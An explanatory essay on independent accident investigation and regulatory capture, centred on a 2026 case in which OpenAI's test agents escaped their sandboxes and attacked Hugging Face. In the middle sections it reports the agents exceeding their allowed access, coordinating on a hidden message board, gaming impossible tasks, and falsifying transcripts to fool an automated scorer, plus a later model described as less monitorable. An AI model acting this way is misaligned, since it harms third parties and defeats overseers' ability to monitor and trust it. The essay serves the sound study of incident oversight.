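# Independent statutory investigations of AI incidents and the danger of regulatory capture

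## What a safety investigation is, and how it differs from a prosecution

A safety investigation aims to find the causes of an accident and prevent it from happening again, and leaves punishment and compensation to others. The US government has investigated air crashes since the 1920s and later extended the practice to other transport and to chemical plants. In the strongest form, a statute requires a particular body to investigate, lets its staff demand documents and testimony, and keeps the body separate from the agency that writes the industry's rules.

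Artificial intelligence (AI) mostly lacks an equivalent. When an AI system causes serious harm, or nearly does, the people best placed to find out why usually work for the company that built it. As of late 2026, outsiders mostly see the evidence only if the company agrees. Researchers have proposed giving investigators legal powers, but those powers would do little good if the investigators came to share the company's outlook. In a regulator, this failing is called regulatory capture, which means that the agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The commission that Japan's parliament set up after the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima found that the industry had captured its regulator, so Fukushima is a demanding test for any proposed system of AI investigations.

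### Four inquiries into one accident

Suppose a storage tank at an American chemical plant bursts and kills two workers. Inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, will ask whether the company broke a rule. Prosecutors may ask whether anyone committed a crime, and the workers' families may sue for damages. Safety investigators will ask why the tank burst, and the causes they find may include a bad weld, a cut in the maintenance budget, an unanswered alarm and the lack of a needed rule. If the government's own conduct is in doubt, politicians may also set up a public inquiry.

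| Inquiry | Purpose | Usual powers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's enforcement inquiry | Find and correct breaches of existing rules | Inspections, demands for records | Citations, fines, orders |
| Criminal or civil case | Decide guilt, or liability for damages | Search warrants, subpoenas, compulsory exchange of documents | Verdict and sentence, or an award of damages |
| Safety investigation | Find causes and prevent recurrence | Entry to the site, subpoenas, laboratory tests | Public report with non-binding recommendations |
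| Public inquiry | Establish publicly what happened and how institutions behaved | Anything from none to a parliament's own powers | Report to parliament or government |

(A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, which a court can enforce.)

Safety investigations and prosecutions differ most in what they treat as a cause. A court has to tie the event to a defendant. When a US Senate committee recommended a board to investigate chemical accidents in 1989, it wanted the board to follow an "all cause" theory and look at every circumstance that contributed to an accident and that someone could change. The committee's report, preserved in the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History*, shows that it expected some conclusions to be only probable, with wording such as "in all likelihood". An engineer can redesign a valve based on such a conclusion, although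 a judge could not convict on it.

The purpose of an investigation also affects who takes part. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. A regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation* defines its investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties". The NTSB excludes lawyers, claimants and insurers, but it may invite the companies whose products or staff were involved to supply technical experts. A prosecutor would be unlikely to ask a suspect for this kind of help. It makes sense for a safety investigator because the manufacturer often understands the machine best, but it also gives a company with an interest in the findings a role in the inquiry.

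### Why a regulator is a poor judge of its own part

The U.S. Senate committee gave two reasons against letting regulators investigate accidents, although this would be cheaper because they already have inspectors, legal powers and knowledge of the industry. An agency that both makes rules and investigates accidents is unlikely to admit quickly that its rules were inadequate. Its investigators also tend to look for violations, "almost to the exclusion of other contributing factors", because violations are what they can act on.

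Even an honest regulator would face both problems. Suppose its investigators find that the company with the burst tank had obeyed every rule. They can call the accident bad luck, or they can conclude that the rules were wrong, which would reflect badly on the colleagues who drafted them and the inspector who passed the plant last spring. That tempts them to choose bad luck, and capture adds another motive to do so.

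The committee also doubted that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would use its new authority to prevent chemical accidents at all if Congress left the matter to the agency's discretion. So it wanted an outside body of experts whose recommendations the head of the EPA would have to answer in public, and it hoped this "organizational tension" would push the agency to act.

American transport had arrived at the same separation over half a century. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress first gave air accident investigation to the Department of Commerce in 1926, and the work passed in 1940 to a bureau of the Civil Aeronautics Board. In 1967 Congress placed the new NTSB, nominally independent, within the new Department of Transportation. But that department also regulated transport and ran parts of it, so an accident might expose faults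 in its own work. In 1974 Congress removed the NTSB from the department, reasoning that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from every other agency. The separation took effect on 1 April 1975, a date the board celebrated in *We Are All Safer* (2005). *Advancing Safety* (1994), a review of Canada's transport safety board, held that the investigator must be independent of operator and regulator, and visibly so.

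The drawback of separating investigation from regulation is that the people who understand the accident cannot order anyone to fix anything. Some designs for AI avoid this by combining the two jobs. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a single government agency that would investigate the causes of an AI incident and then require developers to improve their safeguards. That would be faster than making recommendations. But by the second or third incident, the agency would be investigating the failure of safeguards it had itself imposed, which would put it in the same position as the Department of Transportation before 1974.

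### Standing boards and ad hoc commissions

The NTSB is a permanent board set up by statute to investigate accidents. It covers aviation, roads, railways, shipping and pipelines, and has investigated more than 153,000 aviation accidents since 1967. It does not write rules, which in aviation is the job of the Federal Aviation Administration.

Congress created the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the body the Senate committee had asked for, in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. It modeled the CSB on the NTSB and gave it no power to regulate or fine. By its own count, the CSB has sent teams to roughly 180 incidents since 1998 and issued more than 1,000 recommendations.

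Japan's parliament, the Diet, created the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC) in 2011 as an ad hoc commission to investigate only that accident. The Diet appointed ten outside experts, who heard almost 1,200 people and reported in July 2012. NAIIC was the first inquiry of its kind in 66 years of postwar government, according to *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), a scholarly comparison of NAIIC with three other inquiries into the accident. The Cabinet appointed one of the three, a private foundation ran another, and the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), investigated itself.

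A standing board can start at once. NTSB investigators are on call day and night, whereas NAIIC did not begin work until December 2011, nine months after the Fukushima reactors failed. NAIIC then finished in about seven months, and standing boards are sometimes slower. The Senate committee considered six months normal for a chemical accident report. The CSB met reasonable deadlines in its good years and had serious trouble in others, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ).

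The two kinds of body also attract different people. The CSB employs chemical and mechanical engineers, many of whom have worked in the industry, and they will understand a ruptured pipe sooner than outsiders will. NAIIC's members included diplomats, lawyers and journalists as well as scientists, and its chairman, Kurokawa Kiyoshi, was a professor of internal medicine. Outsiders have fewer former colleagues they might offend, which was a considerable advantage at Fukushima because much of the suspicion fell on relations between the company and its regulators.

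A temporary commission cannot follow up on its findings after it disbands. Of the four inquiries, only NAIIC held that the earthquake, and not only the tsunami, might have damaged vital equipment at reactor 1. The other three thought the evidence pointed to the tsunami. Radiation had kept investigators away from the equipment, and all four asked for a fuller inspection later, by which time NAIIC would no longer exist to revise or defend its view. A standing board can return to an open question, and it can notice when a new explosion resembles one from a decade ago.

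Politics can affect both, but at different times. A commission is most vulnerable while it is being set up. *Lessons From Fukushima* recounts that the opposition Liberal Democratic Party feared the Cabinet's inquiry would blame earlier LDP-led governments, which had promoted nuclear power. Members of the governing party were at first wary of a rival inquiry by the Diet, and gave way only when opposition parties jointly submitted a bill. Once appointed, though, the commissioners did not have to worry about securing another budget.

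A small investigation board that depends on an annual appropriation has reason to think about whom its next report will offend. Congress authorised the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in 1990 but did not fund it until 1998, according to the CSB's fact sheet. In 2017, when the board had 40 staff and $11 million a year, the White House proposed to abolish it. The board defended itself in *Agency Roles and Responsibilities* as the only one of 19 threatened agencies with a safety mandate. Its future came into question again before Congress approved $14 million for fiscal 2026, according to the American Society of Safety Professionals' notice *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026).

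### AI incidents, serious incidents and near misses

An investigator of AI incidents would need to know which events to investigate, and the terms are still unsettled. In the broad sense, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from press reports, uses a similar definition. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cites one of its entries, about a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet.

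"Serious incident" is a narrower, legal term. Under the European Union's AI Act it covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An example is the 2016 crash that killed a Tesla's owner when Autopilot failed to detect a truck crossing the car's path.

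A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, as when a self-driving car runs a red light and the junction happens to be empty. Definitions of an incident differ on whether to include near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the AI Act and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) define incidents by harm that has actually occurred, while the AI Incident Database also admits near harm. Ortega points out that incident regimes in nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biology count near misses or early warning signs. They do so because a near miss can have the same cause as a fatal accident, and investigators can learn from it without anyone having died. A body with a legal duty to investigate needs a tighter definition than a database does, or it will have more cases than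 it can handle.

Many AI incidents have been recorded so far, but few have been investigated. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and 4,743 associated reports in the database, and they accept the criticism that press coverage generally lacks the technical detail developers could learn from. The database's editors began asking companies for their own accounts, but got them for only 5.8% of new incidents. Public bodies did investigate the first killing of a pedestrian by a self-driving car, because it was a transport accident, and they published their findings. Using those reports, a researcher named Macrae identified 24 separate sources of risk, from technical faults to organisational culture. If software of the same quality had failed in a hospital or a bank, there would probably have been no such reports.

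### The five parts of an investigation

Investigating bodies differ in five main ways, and the CSB's statute, published as the CSB's *Legislative Authority*, addresses each. The trigger is the event that starts an investigation, which for the CSB is an accidental chemical release that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages property. Powers are what the investigators may demand, and the CSB can issue subpoenas and enter the site. Independence means freedom from direction by interested parties. No other agency may supervise the CSB or require approval of its reports before publication. Blame rules govern what others may do with the findings, and nobody may use the CSB's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages. Follow-up is what happens to the recommendations. The EPA and the Department of Labor must answer the CSB in writing within 180 days and give reasons if they refuse.

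Japan's other inquiries suggest what happens when an investigation lacks legal powers or independence. The private commission had no powers. TEPCO's top executives refused to be interviewed or to release documents, and the commission had to rely heavily on the Cabinet committee's interim report for the technical course of the accident. TEPCO's own inquiry had full access but no independence. Eight employees ran it, and the company hired a panel of outside experts to check the result. The panel's chairman, Yagawa Genki, conceded that it "had no authority" over TEPCO, and he had attended none of the hundreds of hearings. After a public outcry, the company repudiated much of what its report had said about responsibility.

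The Cabinet's committee also had no legal power to compel anyone, yet it conducted almost 800 interviews. *Lessons From Fukushima* found that the four reports largely agreed on the fundamental problems, though TEPCO's differed on some points. NAIIC wrote that without its work many facts about collusion between regulators and others might never have come out. That may be true, but NAIIC had an interest in saying so. An inquiry can evidently learn a lot through voluntary cooperation when a government is asking and the whole country is watching. The private commission had less of both advantages, and its position is closer to that of most people who have tried to investigate an AI incident, including the 2026 case that involved OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

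## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: an investigation that depended on consent

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its AI models could hack. It ran the models as agents, meaning that they could act through software tools instead of only answering questions. Each agent was supposed to stay in its own sealed test environment, but some reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers.

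OpenAI took about a week to notice that its own agents had breached Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) describes the sequence of events in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether it had affected its own data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert. By 20 July the company had evidence that the intruders were its own agents, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

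No standing board had the job of finding out why this happened, so OpenAI chose two outside nonprofits and asked them to investigate: METR, which tests the abilities and risks of AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI also wrote its own report.

### The terms of the inquiry

Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, conducted the investigation with Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. They set out their terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agreement dated from 29 July and listed seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and whether they tried to conceal it. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI requested the other, which was whether the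 test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the test's target programs cannot be broken into in the way the instructions require. Agents given an impossible task tended to look for ways to cheat.

What the agreement left out matters more. The investigators were not to assess:

- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern of similar incidents
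- how it arose in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how far the security breach extended
- how OpenAI had investigated the incident, and what it planned to change

OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It explained that a model first gained administrator access to an internal system on the first date, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the second. The investigators had no mandate to confirm the first of these claims. Two episodes that OpenAI had itself described in public fell outside the window. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and they went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. In practice the window was narrower still, because nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. (A transcript is the record of one agent's run, including its actions and, where the developer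 keeps it, its written reasoning.)

These terms were far narrower than the "all cause" approach intended for the CSB. The outsiders could study the agents in detail but could not examine the company's decisions.

Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators generous access and expanded it over time. The first plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, and ended with about 1,300, plus a copy of the agents' main message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could only request data and could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not question the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated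 and encrypted it.

Pointing out gaps worked even though the investigators could not compel OpenAI to do anything. They could still report publicly that their data were incomplete, which would have reflected badly on the company. This kind of pressure works only if a company cares about its reputation and the investigators know what is missing.

OpenAI also controlled publication. It agreed to let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and the investigators had to paraphrase some of the others. They declared that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One noted removal concerned how the main model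 was trained and used, which is an obvious place to look for causes.

METR took no payment, in line with its policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. The three investigators used about $400,000 worth in six days. OpenAI also raised its usual rate limits for them and switched off filters that had been blocking the work. This help was not income, and it would be unfair to call it a fee. But the investigators could not have read the evidence in the time they had without it, so they depended on the company under investigation for both the data and the means to analyse it.

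### What the investigators found

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate through an internal service that supplied them with software. The agents used the service as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. They assigned tasks, handed work to successors and developed rules for sharing equipment. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, over 90% took part, although their written reasoning showed they recognised it as outside their task.

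The investigators also corrected press reports that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. According to the investigators, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they spent most of their effort trying to fool it, and they hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how it worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so an agent could have submitted its illegitimate answer and received full marks.

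This result is valuable because it suggests specific remedies, such as removing impossible tasks and separating agents that run side by side. Lawyers reviewing documents would probably have missed it. Reaching it required people who could interpret the agents' reasoning and a company willing to show them that reasoning.

The agents' number and persistence might have had other causes that the inquiry could not examine. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed one another's orders so readily. The investigators could not check this because it was outside the inquiry's scope.

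### Altered records and unreliable readers

Some of the agents had tried to falsify their own transcripts, a problem that accident investigators do not normally expect with a flight recorder. The agents expected the scorer to read the transcripts, so they looked for ways to make the record show one action while they carried out another. They succeeded in parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the investigators examined.

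Every falsification the investigators found was a small, obvious test. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators searched for subtler cases and found none, but they admitted that skilful tampering would be hard to detect and that their search had missed some instances they later found by other means. They also found no sign that an agent had later erased part of its record, but they could not rule it out, especially for the days after 13 July, when agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems.

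To estimate how much their transcripts were missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the investigators had a little over 90% of the activity. That is a good sample for describing what the agents generally did, but it is less reliable for establishing whether a particular agent did a particular thing.

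The second difficulty was the amount of text. Most transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Three people could not read them in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to other AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. One omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

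The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, submitted under an innocent-looking label, without making clear that the act was deceptive. The researchers did not catch it lying, but could not rule it out. Their descriptions of the agents' motives therefore deserve less confidence than their counts of agents and messages, and they said they understood this incident less well than simpler ones.

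Legal powers would not have solved this, because somebody still has to read the million pages that a subpoena can produce. The main benefit of such powers here would have been time, since an investigator who did not depend on an invitation could have stayed for months and checked far more by hand.

### The wish to be invited back

METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that they knew while drafting that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in". They said this concern had affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

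There is no reason to doubt the investigators about the conclusions, since the figures are unflattering to OpenAI and the report lists its own weaknesses at length. Any bias would more likely affect wording and emphasis. OpenAI sent feedback beyond its redactions, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Some of those changes were probably improvements, but a reader who has only the final version cannot tell which.

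The investigators argue that the arrangement set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI let outsiders in before its own inquiry had finished, gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts with raw reasoning, and made busy staff available. They first arrived eight days after OpenAI disclosed its role and published four weeks later, on 26 August. NAIIC, by comparison, took nine months to start. OpenAI could have refused, and if researchers respond to openness with the harshest possible reading, the next company may well do so.

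Both points hold. The precedent gives a willing company a good model to follow, but it does nothing about an unwilling one, and it makes investigators responsible for keeping future companies willing to cooperate. A statutory board's staff can investigate the next accident even if the companies dislike them.

### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day. According to Forlini, it was 37 pages long, compared with 91 for the outside inquiry, and it left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents and contained no code or actual messages. Hugging Face's account, published a month earlier, had included code and evidence from its systems.

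OpenAI's report did go further than the independent one on one subject, the weeks before July, because only OpenAI could write about them. OpenAI traced the first attempts to get around its controls to 8 May, when an agent faced a task that needed files it could not reach. On 12 May another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team saw one doing so and using the message board.

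A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents in the hacking test and recognised that the agents were using an improvised message board. The staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the internal service, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weakness it had found and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The agents began a new message board the next day.

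OpenAI wrote that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Yet some of its staff had seen agents using a message board in late May, and others had identified one on 27 June. The central question for a safety investigation would be why that knowledge did not reach the people who approved the restart. Perhaps the responders thought it harmless, or had not been told whom to alert, or stopping the tests would have been costly. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response and said it was still reviewing how it handles such incidents, but that review is internal. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine this part, did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify it. OpenAI also engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike,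 to validate key findings, but because OpenAI engaged them, they are not independent of it in the way an investigation board would be.

The two reports also leave open whether the messages on the earlier board survive. OpenAI told the investigators that switching to a fresh copy of the internal service on 6 July had erased them all, but its own report said that it had preserved the compromised copy's storage. Both statements may be true, because the new copy could have started empty while the old storage survived. The investigators saw one transcript from before the switch and no activity on the board between 26 June and 6 July. For that interval, they had OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. An official with a subpoena could have demanded the storage and checked it for the messages.

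### What emerged in September

Within two weeks of the reports, there were signs that the excluded questions were important. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had written the posts and had used the site to communicate for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew of this by June and cut off the agents' access. Blumenthal asked why the company had not disclosed it.

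The letter is not conclusive, because the senator was relying on other people's research and agents can misidentify themselves. But if that research is right, the July message board was one of several, and an inquiry confined to one board and one attack gave the public an accurate picture of only a small part of the problem. Wijk and colleagues did report that several OpenAI researchers had described a general tendency, since at least May, for the models to improvise such boards, and they listed a possible wider pattern among the questions they had not covered.

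Blumenthal also raised a problem for future investigators. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than its predecessors. Safety researchers, including some who had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, warned that technical changes could make a similar investigation harder. The July inquiry had depended on agents that reasoned in readable text, and no law obliges developers to keep building models that do so.

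### Subpoenas and letters

Public officials also took up the case, each using the legal powers they already had. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, among others, and asked it to preserve evidence. They also demanded that it stop the tests until it could show that it was able to control them.

Alabama moved from requesting information to ordering OpenAI to produce it when Attorney General Steve Marshall's office issued *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026). Its sixteen requests cover almost everything that METR and Redwood could not access. The office demanded all documents about the July intrusion and the testing that led to it, OpenAI's safety measures, and any other incident, whatever its date, in which the company's models broke into a computer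 system. It also forbade OpenAI to destroy relevant documents and required it to explain who had destroyed any that no longer exist, when, and why.

This gives investigators much more power to obtain evidence than an invitation does, but the purpose is different. According to the state's announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Priest, 2026), the investigation aims to determine whether OpenAI violated consumer-protection law. An attorney general who finds no violation can end the investigation without telling anyone why the agents escaped.

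One of the sixteen requests could make a safety investigation harder. It calls for the identity of everyone at OpenAI who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. As The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out, that covers any test at any time. These employees may be the best witnesses to what went wrong in May and June. But they may hesitate to put their next concern in writing if they expect the company's lawyers to pass their names to a state enforcement office.

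Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on 10 August asking for the agents' logs, among other things. OpenAI replied on 31 August by pointing to its public presentation, its blog post and the outside reports. Casar (2026) called this insufficient, objecting that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for public release. He listed open questions, such as how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, how the company had classified the models' risk before the tests, and whether it had informed any government agency. Blumenthal asked when the board's safety committee had learned of the breaches and used the case to argue for his bill on mandatory independent audits.

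Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry as chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted important details from its report. Unlike a single member of Congress, a Senate subcommittee can issue subpoenas, but Hawley began with a letter.

California followed with an investigation in September and then a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Duball also mentions press reports of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into several AI developers. Delaware, whose Department of Justice had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, is the latest state to open an investigation (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

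| Who is asking | Can they compel an answer? | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | Subpoena issued 20 August, answer due 14 September |
| Representative Casar | No | Second letter 2 September, full answers due 15 September |
| Senator Blumenthal | No | Letter 9 September, answers due 24 September |
| Senator Hawley's subcommittee | Yes, if it issues a subpoena | Sixteen questions and document requests, due 1 October |
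| California attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | Subpoena announced 1 October |
| Delaware Department of Justice | Yes, by subpoena | Subpoena reported 2 November |

None of these inquiries appears to have published an account of the causes by early December 2026, though they may yet obtain what METR and Redwood could not. So far, the officials have shown a weaker grasp of the evidence than the researchers did, including on two details that an engineer would need to get right when deciding what to fix. Casar wrote that agents had tried to alter their logs "to avoid detection", and Blumenthal also described agents worried about being caught. But in every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Casar also wrote that OpenAI had let its evaluations continue after both the June and the July alerts, but OpenAI paused a number of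 them after the July alert.

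## How regulatory capture works

Most of the officials now looking into the Hugging Face incident have to learn from OpenAI how OpenAI's systems work. Regulators of complicated industries often depend on the companies they oversee in this way. This dependence is one of several ways an agency can come to serve those companies without anyone paying a bribe.

### Five routes to capture

| Route | What goes in | What comes out |
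|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Money and effort from a few companies with a lot at stake, while each member of the public has little at stake | Rules that favour the companies, which few voters notice |
| Dependence for information | The industry's data, studies and draft standards, and too few officials to check them | Rules based on the industry's own estimates |
| Job movement | The prospect of a later job with a regulated company | Lenient supervision |
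| A duty to promote | A legal or financial interest in the industry's growth | Reluctance to impose costs or publicise faults |
| Shared outlook | Common backgrounds, admiration, friendship | Sincere decisions in the industry's favour |

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the US quota on oil imports, which he said cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 per person, too little to make most people study oil policy, but the refiners gained enough to pay for lobbyists and election campaigns. Refiners preferred a quota to a cash subsidy because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery.

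Stigler's tests gave his theory mixed support. As he predicted, states set stricter weight limits on trucks where the railways ran short hauls and so competed with trucks most directly. He was less successful at predicting when states would start licensing occupations such as barbering, and he admitted those results were not robust.

Lobbyists try to change what officials want, but a company can also influence officials who want only to do their jobs, by supplying the information they use. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) gives the example of OSHA, the US workplace regulator. Between 1971 and 2004, the number of workers it covered doubled to 115 million while its staff shrank slightly, and it used standards written by trade and professional associations. In 1974, when it regulated vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastic, it relied on industry consultants who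 estimated that compliance would cost $1 billion. Companies actually spent less than $280 million, and an overestimate that large can make a worthwhile rule look too expensive.

The third route is often called the revolving door. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why a company may prefer it to bribery. A bribe has to stay secret, but everyone at the agency can see where a former colleague now works, so a good job shows them that the company rewards leniency. The evidence that this happens often is weaker than its reputation suggests. Agrell and Gautier cite studies in which only a small fraction of regulatory staff sought or obtained jobs in the industry they had regulated. Such moves were more common in American finance, where 148 former employees of the regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. But that figure does not show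 that any of them had been lenient, and an inspector might also impress a future employer by being tough.

An agency may also have its own reasons to want the industry to grow. The standard example is Japan's main nuclear regulator, NISA, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power (Kurokawa and Ninomiya 2018, *Examining Regulatory Capture*). Fees can have the same effect as a legal duty to promote an industry. The US Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, collected fees from the institutions it supervised and seemed to attract them by promising lenient supervision. It let one of them, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection so that the bank looked sounder than it was.

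In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak drew attention to the last route. He argued that regulators, like other people, more readily believe those they see as members of their own group, those they look up to and those they know socially. In one experiment he cites, researchers named some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia scores but in effect at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. A bank lobbyist who has the same law degree as a regulator but earns more may have a similar advantage.

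Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection agency. A bank executive introduced himself to an employee of the bank's existing regulator, thinking he was one of the visitors. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

### Telling capture from honest agreement

A regulator who agrees with a company may simply be right. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people make the accusation far too easily, and they reserve the word for cases in which an industry intentionally and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should be able to show:

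- an account of the public interest that others could challenge and prove wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift

The first condition is difficult to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the laws that the legislature has passed as one measure of the public interest.

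The third condition rules out much of the familiar evidence for capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the industry's new federal regulator. Olney wrote that the older such a commission grew, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as proof of capture, proves only that one interested observer expected capture to happen.

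Suppose an AI regulator decides that an incident needs no investigation, as the developer had urged. To prove regulatory capture, an accuser would have to show that the law called for an investigation, that the regulator had previously investigated such events, and that the developer had worked to change that practice. Evidence of the developer's efforts would probably be in private emails and diaries. An investigation board with the power to subpoena both the regulator and the company could look for that evidence and test the suspicion of capture, which outsiders cannot do.

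Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the benefits still exceed the costs. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and they object to people who find some industry influence and conclude that the agency should be abolished.

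Their standard is demanding enough to miss real cases, as they acknowledge. In the 1990s, while a Californian was suing Citibank over late fees, the main regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed such fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant that only South Dakota, where Citibank had put its credit card business, could limit the bank's late fees. Citibank won the case. Kwak sees this as part of a long campaign to free banks from state rules, but grants that a reasonable official could have believed that uniform rules would make credit cheaper. In a later essay, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) "completely" conceded that it is hard to isolate the effect of culture on any decision.

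The test is therefore better for judging an accusation against a particular agency than for designing a new one. Companies have different people approve and make payments without first proving that anyone has stolen. Similarly, a legislature can keep investigators at a distance from an industry on much weaker evidence than it would need to call them captured.

### When silence pays: a worked example

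Laffont and Tirole (1988) modelled the bargain between a company and its regulator in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, published in a journal in 1991. In their model, Congress pays a company to provide a service but does not know whether the company's costs are low or high. A regulatory agency sometimes finds out. If the costs are low, the company profits from the agency's silence because Congress keeps overpaying. The company will therefore spend up to all of that profit on favours for the agency.

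A dollar that the company spends on favours is worth only 1/(1+λ) dollars to the agency, where λ (lambda) reflects legal risk and the waste involved in disguising a payment as a job or a dinner. Congress can keep the agency honest by paying it a bonus for reporting that the company's costs are low, provided that the bonus is at least the company's profit from the agency's silence divided by (1+λ).

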